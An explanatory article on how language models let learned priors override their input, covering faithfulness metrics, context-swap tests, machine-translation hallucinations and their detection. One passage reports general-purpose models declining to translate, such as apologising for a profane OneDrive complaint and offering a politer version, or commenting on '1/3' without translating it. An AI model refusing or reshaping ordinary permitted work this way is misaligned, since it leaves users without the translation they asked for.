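# When a language model's learned prior overrides the context it is given

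## What a prior and a context are in a text generator

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and uses those probabilities to write. Most uses start from an input, such as a sentence to translate, a document to summarise, an image to describe or an instruction to carry out. The output usually follows the input, but sometimes the model writes what its training made likely, regardless of what the input contains.

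In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA model a document listing Argentina's football World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. The model answered "Two", which was correct until December 2022. This is a prior override, in which the model produces what its training favours even though the input calls for something else and the task is to follow the input. Systems that translate, answer questions or describe images can all fail this way because they produce text by much the same procedure.

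### One token at a time

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling) or always take the most likely token (greedy decoding).

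Almost any language task can be framed this way. Given the question "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?", a model should assign a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" is in the text, to "Darwin". It does not look the answer up in a separate step. The words it has already generated also become input, so an early mistake affects everything after it.

Shi and colleagues write the probability of the next token y as p(y | c, x, earlier words), where the bar means "given", x is the query, and c is the context, meaning whatever the output should depend on. Running the same network without c, and with everything else unchanged, gives the distribution p(y | x, earlier words), which is the prior. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so y can also stand for an answer.

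The prior is how a model's weights behave on a shorter input, one without the context, and no separate part of the network holds it. Some of it is parametric knowledge, the facts that the model stored in its weights during training. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) contrasts this with the knowledge that a prompt or a retrieved document supplies. The prior also covers grammar, stock phrases and habits of style. One test that Shi and colleagues use asks for a quotation ending in "early" and then supplies the opening "Better late than". The instruction is the context, and the prior is the model's tendency to complete the proverb with "never". In translation, the context is the source sentence, and without it the model would still write fluent text in the target language.

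A model therefore has a different prior for every query, and some are much stronger than others. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is told Harry hugged Voldemort and asked how friendly the two are. One would expect their rivalry in the Harry Potter books to affect the answer. If the model is told instead that Susie hugged Alia, it has little information besides the hug. In one model that the paper examined closely, contexts changed the answers less for entities that appeared often in the training data.

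### Faithful and factual

Two standards apply to an answer that a model writes from a context. Faithfulness is agreement with the context, whether or not the context is true. Factuality is agreement with the world, whatever the context contains. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has an example that pulls them apart: the context gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model answers 1998. The answer is factual and unfaithful. Had the model answered 2001, it would have been faithful and wrong. (LLaMA's "Two" fails on both counts.)

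The distinction between faithfulness and factuality comes from research on summarisation. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document. It suggests that hallucination can occur when a text generator gets too little information from its source and behaves more like an open-ended language model, which is close to the idea of prior override. Usage has varied since. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers treat the source text itself as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same. The choice of definition affects evaluation, because scoring factuality requires an outside authority, while scoring faithfulness requires only the evidence the model should have used. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination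 Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), comparing results across hallucination benchmarks partly means comparing definitions.

Prior override is a failure of faithfulness. It can even raise factuality, when the context is wrong and the model's stored fact is right.

### An example in numbers

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, A and B. Without a document, the model gives A a probability of 0.7, B 0.2 and everything else 0.1. It then receives a document that gives B as the answer, and the probabilities become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

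| Answer | Without the document | With the document | Pointwise mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.34 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.69 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The document has doubled B's probability, but under greedy decoding the model still answers A. Anyone who saw only the answer would conclude that the document had no effect. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports such cases in a real model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers asked it 500 questions about official languages, each after a false sentence such as "The official language of Brazil is French." Some of these sentences greatly raised the probability of the answer they contained without making it the most likely answer.

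The last column of the table measures the effect of the document on each answer. Pointwise mutual information is the log of the probability with the context minus the log of the probability without it:

PMI = log p(y | c, x) − log p(y | x)

With natural logarithms, A gets log 0.5 − log 0.7, about −0.34, and B gets log 0.4 − log 0.2, about +0.69. A positive value means that the context made the answer more likely. The measure works for single words as well as whole outputs, and *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) uses a version of it to find the words in a translation that depend most on context. It doesn't show how likely an answer was to begin with. An answer whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has a PMI of 2.3, far above B's, but is still very unlikely. Some decoding methods use PMI to reweight the model's probabilities.

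Du and colleagues average it over all answers, weighting each by its probability with the context, to get a single number for how much a context changed the model's probabilities. In the example, the average is about 0.11. Nguyen and colleagues object that this average doesn't show the direction of the change, since a document that made B less likely could score just as high. The simplest version of their own measure is the change in the probability of a chosen answer, which is +0.2 for B in the example.

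The model began with odds of 3.5 to 1 for A over B and ended with 1.25 to 1. The document therefore shifted the odds toward B by a factor of 2.8, but making B more likely than A required a factor of more than 3.5.

### Why a prior is worth having

A model should have a prior because inputs contain typing errors, blur, background noise and ambiguous words, and a reader who took them all at face value would often be wrong. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence: the probability of an interpretation, given the evidence, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that it would have produced that evidence.

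Jurafsky and Martin give an example from spelling correction in which a writer types "acress". Based on common typing errors, "actress" is about 13 times more likely than "across" to be mistyped this way. But "across" is about 13 times more common in English, and when the corrector multiplies each word's frequency by its chance of producing the typo, "across" scores slightly higher. This is the wrong choice, because the phrase was "a stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour". The crude prior outweighed good evidence, and a better prior corrects the error. Under a model that takes neighbouring words into account, "versatile actress whose" is 210 times more likely than "versatile across whose", so the corrector chooses "actress".

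Their other example, "two of thew", shows how a corrector can introduce errors. "Thew" is a real but rare word for muscular strength. If the writer mistypes one word in twenty, "the" scores 35 times higher than "thew", so the corrector changes the word. This helps most writers but is wrong for anyone who meant "thew". Basic correctors like this one tend to replace rare but correct words, especially names. The right choice depends on how reliable the typing is. If the probability of every typo falls by the same factor, "thew" scores higher once the writer mistypes fewer than about one word in 670.

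Neural models seem to do something similar, though less neatly. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tested four models that take both text and images, giving each a passage and a picture that supported different answers. Blurring the picture moved the models towards the passage's answer, and randomly replacing words in the passage moved them towards the picture's. A strict Bayesian formula, which adds the evidence from each source to the prior on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 48 to 72 percent of the variation in the models' preferences. Allowing each model to weight text and image unequally raised the range to 69 to 86 percent.

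Models can also give the prior too little weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tests models on sums such as 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, after a calculator has reported 137. A Bayesian reasoner would give its prior log-odds a weight of exactly 1 in the final answer, but the nine models measured gave theirs weights between 0.20 and 0.65. In this setting, the usual danger is that a model accepts a wrong report, especially one that matches a mistake it was already likely to make.

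So whether a model is wrong to follow its prior over the context depends on the task. In the running example, the odds shift by a factor of 2.8, which is how far a Bayesian would move them for a document that is right about 74 percent of the time, if a wrong document always named B when the truth was A. For someone who wants the true answer and has found B on an unreliable web page, A is a sensible reply. But if the question is what answer the page gives, A is wrong, however unreliable the page. Nguyen and colleagues draw the same distinction between summarising a news article, which requires faithfulness to it, and criticising its objectivity, which may require outside knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) found that in tasks that need stored knowledge, a passage with persuasive explanations led models away from correct answers they would otherwise have given. Augenstein regards the question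 of when a context should overrule a model's memory as underexplored.

### Changing the context

The basic test for prior override is to keep the query, change or remove the context, and see whether the output changes. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, used the simplest version, removal. Average accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.31 without the document, so most of the performance came from reading. The remaining 0.31 included well-known public facts that a model can supply from memory, such as the 2030 date for the malaria targets.

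Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, argue that removing the context is a flawed test, because an input with a piece missing is unlike anything in the model's training data and a change in output may reflect that strangeness. They swap the context instead. In one of their tasks, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. When the model finds an implication or a contradiction, they replace the first sentence with a random one from the same data, repeat this five times, and count how often the answer changes. Two random sentences are rarely related, so a model that uses the first sentence should nearly always change its answer. When they checked samples by hand across ten datasets, a change was the right response in 92 to 100 percent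 of cases.

A stricter test edits the context so that the right answer changes. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, did this with examples that a model could get right from the second sentence alone. Models given both sentences still used the first, so being able to answer without the context doesn't prove that a model ignores it.

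In *EpiQAL* (2026), a set of questions about epidemiological articles, models scored lower when given a randomly chosen article than when given no article. This suggests that they used the articles, since text they ignored could hardly have lowered their scores.

A changed output shows that the context had some influence, but an unchanged output is harder to interpret. If the document and the model's memory agree, either could have produced the answer. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) consider this problem impossible to solve from outputs alone. Many experiments therefore use documents that contradict what the model remembers. Even then, an unchanged answer has at least three possible explanations. The model may have failed to extract the relevant content from the context, extracted it but discounted it as unreliable, or given it appropriate weight but had a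 prior strong enough to outweigh it.

Language models do discount claims in their context. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, presented the same false claims, for instance that grass is purple, either as definite or as an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B gave the claim's answer 90 percent of the time under the confident wording and 14 percent under the doubtful one. It had evidently processed the claim, and a careful reader would also give less weight to a rumour. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) examines a different failure, in which new information about a situation should change a model's decision and does not. Poor comprehension was not the main cause of this failure. The paper classifies 121 written explanations from 11 models by whether they take the new information into account, dismiss it as fabricated, or refuse a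 type of action whatever the circumstances.

Asking a model whether it has understood or believes the context doesn't reliably show how the context will affect its answer either. Kawada and Kellis found models that correctly rejected a proposed solution to a logic problem when asked to check it, then used that solution in 93 to 100 percent of cases when asked for an answer.

The probabilities are more informative than the answer, but a single pair of distributions doesn't identify the cause. In the running example, A ends up ahead by 1.25 to 1 if the prior has full weight and the document shifts the odds by a factor of 2.8, or if the prior has half weight and the document shifts them by a factor of only 1.5. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to vary one thing at a time, such as the stated reliability of the source, or the strength of the prior, by replacing Harry and Voldemort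 with Susie and Alia.

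## Translations that lose contact with the source sentence

Prior override is easy to recognise in translation because nearly everything in the output should come from the source sentence. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) gives the example of a German line inviting guests to go up to their rooms, open the windows, breathe deeply and marvel. A German–English system translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The same system turned a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm into a sentence about a centrally located hotel. Both outputs are good English, but the first has no support in its source and the second keeps little besides the mention of Stockholm.

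### What counts as detached

Guerreiro and colleagues trained this system on two thirds of a corpus of 5.8 million sentence pairs and ran it on the rest. They selected 3,415 translations from about 1.3 million clean held-out sentences and had professional translators label them. Most of the selected translations had looked suspicious on at least one automatic check. The translators judged 2,048 to be correct, found ordinary errors in 1,073 and classed 294 as hallucinations.

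| Type | Description | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Repeats words or phrases that the source does not repeat | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." | 86 |
| Strongly detached | Fluent, with much of the content unsupported by the source | The hotel in Stockholm | 90 |
| Fully detached | Fluent, with none of the content supported by the source | The friendly staff | 118 |

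A wrong name or date, however serious, is not a hallucination in this scheme, because the system tried to translate something in the source and got it wrong. Leaving out part of the sentence doesn't count either. Output in the wrong language is a separate problem, since it violates the instruction about which language to write in but may still convey the full content of the source.

The translators compared texts, so their labels don't show whether the system was ignoring the source as it wrote. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, later examined the system's internal computations and found that an unusually low contribution from the source was a good sign of full detachment. The wording of the outputs also suggests that the system was relying on its prior. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, took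 380 examples from the same dataset and found the sentence about the friendly staff 104 times, paired with sources about other things. They thought the data looked synthetic, but a system that had stopped using its source would probably also repeat a few stock sentences.

### One extra word

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018), an early paper on the problem that later papers cite as Lee et al., described translations "completely untethered from the source material" and a method for producing them. The method is to translate a sentence, insert one extra token into the source and translate it again. If the first translation was reasonable and the second has almost nothing in common with it, the second counts as a hallucination. Inserting the token at the beginning of the sentence produced hallucinations most reliably. The team suspected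 that the decoder, the part of the network that generates the output, was unstable, but their attempts to fix the problem on that basis were inconclusive.

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the sentences vulnerable to this are the ones a system has memorised. To measure memorisation, they trained ten German–English models, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 sentence pairs from a set of 160,000. A sentence has a high memorisation value if models trained on it translate it much better than models that were not. One of the most memorised sentences was "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated in the training data as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble".

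They then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones, and put each of 30 common words in front of every sentence. Of the memorised sentences, 51 produced a hallucination at least once, for a total of 431 hallucinations. Only one random sentence did, and only once. The gap shrank to 8 memorised sentences against 4 random ones when the researchers counted only exact matches with the reference translation as memorised.

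This result may arise because the system has linked a whole source sentence to a whole translation, like an entry in a phrase book, without learning how their parts correspond. When an extra word spoils the match, little in the source would then be able to guide the output.

### Bad pairs in the training data

Developers collect much of their training data automatically from the web, and some of the paired sentences are not translations of each other. To test the effect of these mismatches, Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the 160,000 good ones in four patterns and trained a model on each mixture. They tested the models on 21 German sentences. The table shows how each model translated a sentence about an unpleasant situation that "we" want to avoid in future.

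| Mismatched pairs added | Output | Result on the 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | "this is an unpleasant situation that we 're trying to avoid in the future" | No hallucinations |
| Different sources, different targets | "the us, in particular, is not alone" | 7 hallucinations |
| Different sources, 21 targets repeated 1,000 times each | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this" | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of training targets |
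| 21 sources repeated 1,000 times each, different targets | "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" (and so on) | 16 oscillatory hallucinations |
| 21 mismatched pairs repeated 1,000 times each | "that is what she said" | The wrong training target every time |

The football sentence is the clearest case of a prior overriding the source. During training, a thousand unrelated German sentences had the same English target. Nothing in those sources could predict it, so the model could reduce its error only by making the target more likely whatever the source. The German test sentences were not in that model's training data, but it still gave memorised targets for eight of them.

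When one source has a thousand different targets, the source doesn't help the model choose among them. The best prediction is then a mixture of generally common words, which may be why the output repeats itself. The researchers themselves suggest that this pattern makes the decoder unstable, but they did not trace the effect through the network.

The noise barely changed BLEU, the usual quality score, which measures the overlap between a translation and a human reference on a scale from 0 to 100. On an ordinary test set, the clean model scored 33.65 and the four noisy ones scored between 33.26 and 34.03. The effect on hallucinations was weaker from English into German, where the two patterns with non-repeating sources caused 3 and 2 instead of 7 and 9.

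Bad pairs can also spread from one system to the next, because developers often train new systems on the output of old ones. Raunak and colleagues had their models retranslate the original training sentences and estimated the number of hallucinations automatically. The original data contained 41 suspect pairs, compared with 120 in the clean model's output and 688 in the output of the model with repeated targets.

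Noise made up about 12 percent of the training data in this experiment, which is unusually high. In the larger and more natural setting that Guerreiro and colleagues studied, only 4 of the 44 distinct fully detached translations matched a training sentence word for word. The others contained long stretches that were frequent in the training data, so the prior seems to have supplied familiar pieces more often than whole sentences.

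### Text from an unfamiliar domain

Hallucinations become much more common when the input differs from the training data in subject and style. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) compared neural systems with older statistical ones, which assemble a translation from stored translations of short phrases. On unfamiliar text, the neural systems mostly produced fluent sentences with the wrong meaning, whereas the statistical systems' awkward output mostly kept the meaning.

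BLEU does not show this difference. After training on medical text, the statistical system scored 58.4 on medical text and an average of 11.8 in other domains, while the neural system scored 61.5 and 11.7. The scores outside medicine are almost the same, but a reader would notice the problem with the statistical output immediately and might never notice it with the neural output.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, used the same data to count hallucinations. They trained German–English models on medical text and tested them on IT documents, legal texts, film subtitles and the Koran. Two people who knew both languages judged the output, counting a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The rate was 1 to 2 percent on medical text and 33 to 35 percent in the other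 domains.

In one example, the German source sentence is a verse from the Koran that tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. The model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines." It kept the negative command and completed it with a warning from a medicine leaflet.

### How the prefix outweighs the source

That translation begins correctly, and the way it goes wrong suggests a cause in the method of training. For a source c and a human translation y₁, y₂, …, training minimises the sum over all positions of

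−log p(yₜ | c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

During training, the earlier words in this formula always come from the human translation, even where the model would have chosen different ones. This is called teacher forcing. In use there is no human translation, so the model continues from its own earlier words, some of which are wrong. It was never trained to continue from its own mistakes, and the resulting problem is called exposure bias.

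In training, the prefix (the words already written) is always right, and it is often enough to predict the next word. After "Do not drive or use", a model trained on medicine leaflets can predict "machines" without using the German source sentence. Training rewards this shortcut and never includes a wrong prefix that the model could recover from only by using the source. Once the model has written "drive" by mistake, the rest of the leaflet phrase is the most likely continuation. Each further word makes the prefix look more like a leaflet and strengthens the prediction of the next one.

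To test this explanation, Wang and Sennrich compared the probability a model gave to each word of a correct translation with the probability it gave to each word of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the model gave clearly higher probabilities to the correct translation only at the first few words. After that, it gave the two sentences about the same probabilities.

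Suppose a wrong opening is 20 times less likely than the right one. If the source made each of the next ten words of the wrong translation half as likely as the corresponding word of the right one, the whole wrong translation would be about 20,000 times less likely. If the later words are equally likely in both, the wrong translation remains only 20 times less likely, however long the sentence is. If each of the ten words is 1.35 times as likely in the wrong translation because it belongs to a familiar phrase, the two translations are about equally likely.

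This also explains why a wider search produced more hallucinations on unfamiliar text, even though it should find better translations. Unlike greedy decoding, beam search keeps several partial translations and returns the one with the highest overall score. The hallucination rate was 27 to 28 percent with greedy decoding and 37 to 39 percent when beam search kept 50 candidates. A wide search keeps a detached sentence with a low-scoring opening long enough for its later words to compensate. On medical text, the model gave the correct opening a much larger advantage in probability, so a detached sentence was rarely kept long enough for this to happen.

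The random sentences in this comparison were medical, while the correct translations came from other domains, so the model's prior favoured the random sentences. The near tie means that the source did influence the model, with its evidence roughly cancelling that advantage. The model also did not generate the random sentences itself. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) raises a similar objection to another study of over-reliance on the prefix, which forced random openings on a model instead of examining its own hallucinations.

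Wang and Sennrich also tried to remove exposure bias with minimum risk training, in which the model writes several translations and training makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. The model therefore learns from its own prefixes. This reduced the hallucination rate on unfamiliar text from 35 to 29 percent in one version of the model and from 33 to 26 percent in another, with almost no change in BLEU on medical text. Exposure bias thus appears to explain some of the hallucinations, but about four fifths of them remained.

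A test of the German–English system that produced the "friendly staff" translation offers some further support. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 of the system's suspicious translations and had it produce ten alternatives for each, with small random changes to the network. Choosing the best alternative raised the share of correct translations from 33 to 85 percent, so the system was able to translate most of the sentences it had initially got wrong. Fully detached translations were the hardest to repair.

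### When general language models translate

Many people now translate with general language models, which receive an instruction such as "translate this into Italian" along with the source sentence. These models can fail to follow the instruction or depart from the sentence. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) found that they produced different kinds of failures from dedicated translation systems, including "off-target translations, overgeneration, and even failed attempts to translate". Off-target translations are in the wrong language, and overgeneration adds text that has no counterpart in the source.

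Vasileva and Sim, of the translation provider Language Weaver, classified the overgeneration they found in commercial work. Some was oscillatory, such as the Italian word for "wait" repeated without end. Some was fully detached from the source, a category that included refusals and comments. Given a complaint about OneDrive that contained swear words, the model apologised and offered to translate a politer version. Given "1/3", it explained that a fraction needs no translation. In both cases the model seems to have treated the source as a message to answer, which its chatbot training would favour.

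Partial detachment is more common in this kind of output than it was in older systems, and harder to spot. The model may put "Certainly!" before a good translation or add a few plausible words in the middle. For example, where an English source mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", the Dutch translation attributes the programme to North Korea. A balcony's view of the sea becomes a breathtaking view in Italian, and a large colour screen becomes large and bright. Vasileva and Sim call such cases minimally detached. The rest of the translation clearly follows the source, but the prior has added what usually appears in sentences of that sort. North Korea may be the right country, but the translation is still unfaithful because the source sentence doesn't name it.

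Some additions are justified. The English "NSW government architect" became the architect of the government of New South Wales in Italian, and the "Al's" in "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop". Human translators also add words when readers would otherwise be lost, and these additions draw on the same knowledge of what is likely as the mistaken ones. An addition is justified if the source implies it, which can be hard even for a person to judge.

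Wrong-language output is clearest between related languages. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), Bansal, Lewis and colleagues asked several commercial systems to translate sentences about Covid-19. When the target was Kurmanji Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote in Sorani Kurdish, which uses a different script. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini wrote in Kurmanji, so size alone does not explain the larger model's failure.

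Failures of this kind may arise before the model writes any of the translation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, searched inside Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, for what makes it start translating. They used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks a layer's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found 1,004 features that were active in at least 60 percent of a sample of translation prompts, and kept the 45 that pushed the model's internal state in a consistent direction.

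Amplifying one of these features reduced the hallucination rate in English-to-Chinese translation from 19.15 to 10.42 percent. The researchers had found the feature using only English–Chinese examples, but it also reduced the rate from 30.76 to 17.89 percent for Japanese and from 42.48 to 29.47 percent for Arabic. These features therefore seem to represent the task of translating rather than a particular language. Switching off a group of them in a late layer raised the hallucination rate for Chinese by 48 percentage points.

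Wu and colleagues used another language model as the judge, and they counted empty output, refusals and text in the wrong language as hallucinations. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from getting the model to start translating, and less from keeping it close to the source. Amplification also made the model more likely to begin with a label such as "Translation:", which Vasileva and Sim would count as overgeneration. Fine-tuning (further training) lowered the hallucination rate even more than amplification did. The rate was 3.62 percent after training on 20,000 randomly chosen English–Chinese pairs, and 0.90 percent after training on 20,000 good pairs that had barely activated the translation features.

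### How common the failure is now

Detachment is rare in languages with plenty of training data. Earlier studies of dedicated systems on familiar kinds of text found rates between 0.2 and 2 percent, often with noisier data or weaker models than the German–English system. Guerreiro and colleagues confirmed 294 hallucinations among 1.3 million sentences, a minimum rate of about one in 4,400, since the translators checked only a small selection. Bansal and colleagues had four people each rate the same 42 Hindi-to-English translations from Microsoft's service and from Gemini, and each rater found at most one critical error per system.

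Models hallucinate more often when they translate languages with little training data. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* reports hallucination rates well above 10 percent for some directions, mainly in low-resource pairs and in translation out of English. For Dinka, a language of South Sudan, the raters found critical errors, which include misleading mistranslations as well as hallucinations, in 38 to 60 percent of Gemini's English translations. Bansal and colleagues also read the output for Dinka and for Kanuri, which is spoken around Lake Chad, and found hallucinations throughout. In many cases, a model's translations of medical conversations were entirely invented.

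Some of these inventions had no visible connection with the source. GPT-5.4 translated a Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance as a statement that people have ten fingers and ten toes. Others were based on a single recognisable word. Gemini turned a Kanuri sentence about Panama's rules on face masks into one about the Panama Papers and hidden wealth. Religious themes were also frequent. GPT-4o translated the Nigerian Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." This may be because religious texts make up much of the written material available in many small languages, though the study did not test this.

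To some extent, one would expect a model to fall back on its prior here, since even a reader who understands only one word in a sentence has to guess the rest mostly from prior knowledge. But the output gives no sign of this uncertainty, which is dangerous in a health emergency. One Dinka sentence explained that the World Health Organization does not recommend coveralls, but Gemini's English version stated that the organisation had not yet approved masks. Some systems returned a refusal or nothing for Dinka, which is less harmful than a confident but invented translation.

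Dedicated translation services did better than general models on these languages, but still did poorly. Google Translate scored 14 BLEU and GPT-5.4 scored 5 when translating from Dinka into English, compared with 59 and 53 from Hindi. The study tested some small, inexpensive models, so its figures may understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Languages with somewhat more data fell in between. The raters found critical errors in about 7 percent of translations from Lingala and 7 to 11 percent from Eritrean Tigrinya.

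## Detecting output that does not come from the input

Anyone who reads German can tell that "The staff were very friendly and helpful" doesn't translate a German sentence about opening the windows. Most people who use machine translation can't compare the output with the source, and the English looks normal. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that a program can compute for every translation, without a human translation to check against. Some of these scores use only the translation model's own computations, and others need a second model.

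### Four scores

The simplest score is the model's confidence in what it wrote. For a source c and an output of L tokens, the length-normalised log-probability is

(1/L) × the sum over all positions of log p(yₜ | c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Dividing by L stops long sentences from scoring worse just because they are long. A score of −0.2 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.82 per token, and −1 to 0.37. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the score takes almost no extra computation. Guerreiro and colleagues found that it worked better than any other detector they tried that needs no human translation. More targeted methods did badly. One rule flagged low-quality translations that the system had given for several different sources, which should catch cases like the friendly staff example, but only 10 of the 47 translations it flagged were hallucinations.

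A word can have a high log-probability because the source supports it or because the prior does. Researchers have tried to separate the two by measuring the source contribution, which is the share of a prediction that comes from the source tokens. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) did this with layerwise relevance propagation, which passes a fixed total of influence back through the network and divides it among the source tokens and the words already written. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) developed another method, ALTI+, in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*. It needs less computation.

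ALTI+ treats a layer's output vector as a sum of parts, one from each of the layer's inputs. The closer a part is to the sum, the larger its share. Suppose the sum is (4, 2), with parts (3, 1) from one source word, (0, 1) from another and (1, 0) from the words already written. The distances from these parts to the sum, found by adding up the absolute differences, are 2, 5 and 5. The method subtracts each distance from the size of the sum, which is 6, and gets 4, 1 and 1. Dividing by their total gives shares of 67, 17 and 17 percent.

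The method then traces the shares back through all the layers. If the top layer takes 60 percent directly from the source and 40 percent from the earlier words, whose vectors were already half source in the layer below, the source's total share is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The translation's score is the average of this share over all the output tokens.

Attention weights, which show how strongly each position draws on the others, are easier to read off but can mislead. Ferrando and colleagues found that models often attend to the marker at the end of the source sentence when the next word depends mostly on the words already written. The marker carries little information, so attending to it is a way of skipping the source. Skipping the source is normal when producing a word ending or a particle, which may explain why Guerreiro and colleagues found that almost all translations with heavy attention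 to the marker were correct.

ALTI+ leaves out the decoder's feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's parametric knowledge, and the final step that turns a vector into word probabilities. It can therefore show that the source contributed to a prediction without showing that the source made the chosen word more likely.

The other two scores compare the finished texts. LaBSE is a model trained to turn sentences in many languages into vectors, with similar vectors for a sentence and its translation. The LaBSE score is the cosine of the angle between the source's vector and the translation's. The entailment score uses a model that estimates the probability that one sentence implies another, even when they are in different languages. The score is the probability that the source implies the translation multiplied by the probability that the translation implies the source. The first probability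 falls when the translation adds something the source doesn't imply, and the second falls when the translation leaves something out, so the score flags omissions as well as additions.

### Results on known hallucinations

Dale and colleagues tested these scores on the 3,415 labelled translations from Guerreiro and colleagues. They counted 323 hallucinations, compared with 294 in the original paper. Both papers have 2,048 correct translations, so the extra 29 must be ordinary errors in the original count. The counts probably differ because the translators could give a translation more than one label.

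The table shows precision at 90 percent recall. For each score, the researchers set the threshold to catch 90 percent of the hallucinations, then measured what percentage of the flagged translations were hallucinations. COMET-QE is a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation's quality.

| Score | Fully detached only | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 31.0 | 13.9 |
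| ALTI+ source contribution | 67.4 | 12.5 |
| COMET-QE | 6.0 | 14.2 |
| LaBSE similarity | 70.3 | 25.9 |
| Entailment in both directions | 60.4 | 24.1 |

For fully detached translations, source contribution (computed with ALTI+) was more than twice as precise as log-probability and almost as precise as LaBSE, which makes it useful for languages that have no good external model. For hallucinations of all kinds, it was no better than log-probability. Its precision of 12.5 percent was poor, since flagging translations at random would give 9.5 percent on this dataset. Catching 90 percent of the hallucinations would require flagging about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations with ALTI+, or about 1,100 with LaBSE.

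Dale and colleagues suggest that ALTI+ misses partial detachment because it averages the source's contribution over tokens. Suppose the source contributes 60 percent to a normal word and 20 percent to an invented one. A translation of 20 invented words averages 20 percent, which stands out. If only 4 of the 20 words are invented, the average is 52 percent, and ordinary variation between sentences can hide a drop of 8 points. Log-probability has the same problem because it is also an average. On both scores, the strongly detached translations fell into two groups, one resembling full detachment and the other ordinary errors. Only LaBSE clearly ranked fully detached translations lowest and partially detached ones next lowest.

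The comparison may be somewhat biased against log-probability. Guerreiro and colleagues used it and nine other methods to choose which translations to label, so the dataset contains many correct translations that were included because log-probability flagged them. ALTI+, LaBSE and entailment were not among the ten methods. Any hallucination that all ten missed is probably absent from the dataset.

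A larger problem is that the results come from one system and one language pair. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) labelled translations in 18 directions and found that conclusions drawn from a single pair largely did not hold. *OTTAWA* (2024), which proposes a detector based on matching words between the source and its translation, reports that LaBSE was still among the best external detectors in *HalOmi*.

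### Which source words contribute

The results for full detachment suggest that a hallucinating model uses little of the source. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, compared this idea with two others. The source contribution might be local, coming from only a few source tokens, or static, coming from the same source tokens whichever word the model is writing.

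Researchers extended Agarwal and colleagues' method of adding extra tokens to English sentences by also misspelling words and changing capitalization. They collected 2,200 hallucinated Chinese translations this way. One of the English sentences was about Republicans Abroad and the value of each vote. After a few words were misspelled, its translation was a notice that administrators may delete comments.

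Layerwise relevance propagation showed that the source contribution was slightly higher in these hallucinations than in the good translations. In the hallucinations, a few tokens near the start of the sentence contributed most, and this set hardly changed as the model worked through the sentence. In a good translation, the source words that contribute most do change.

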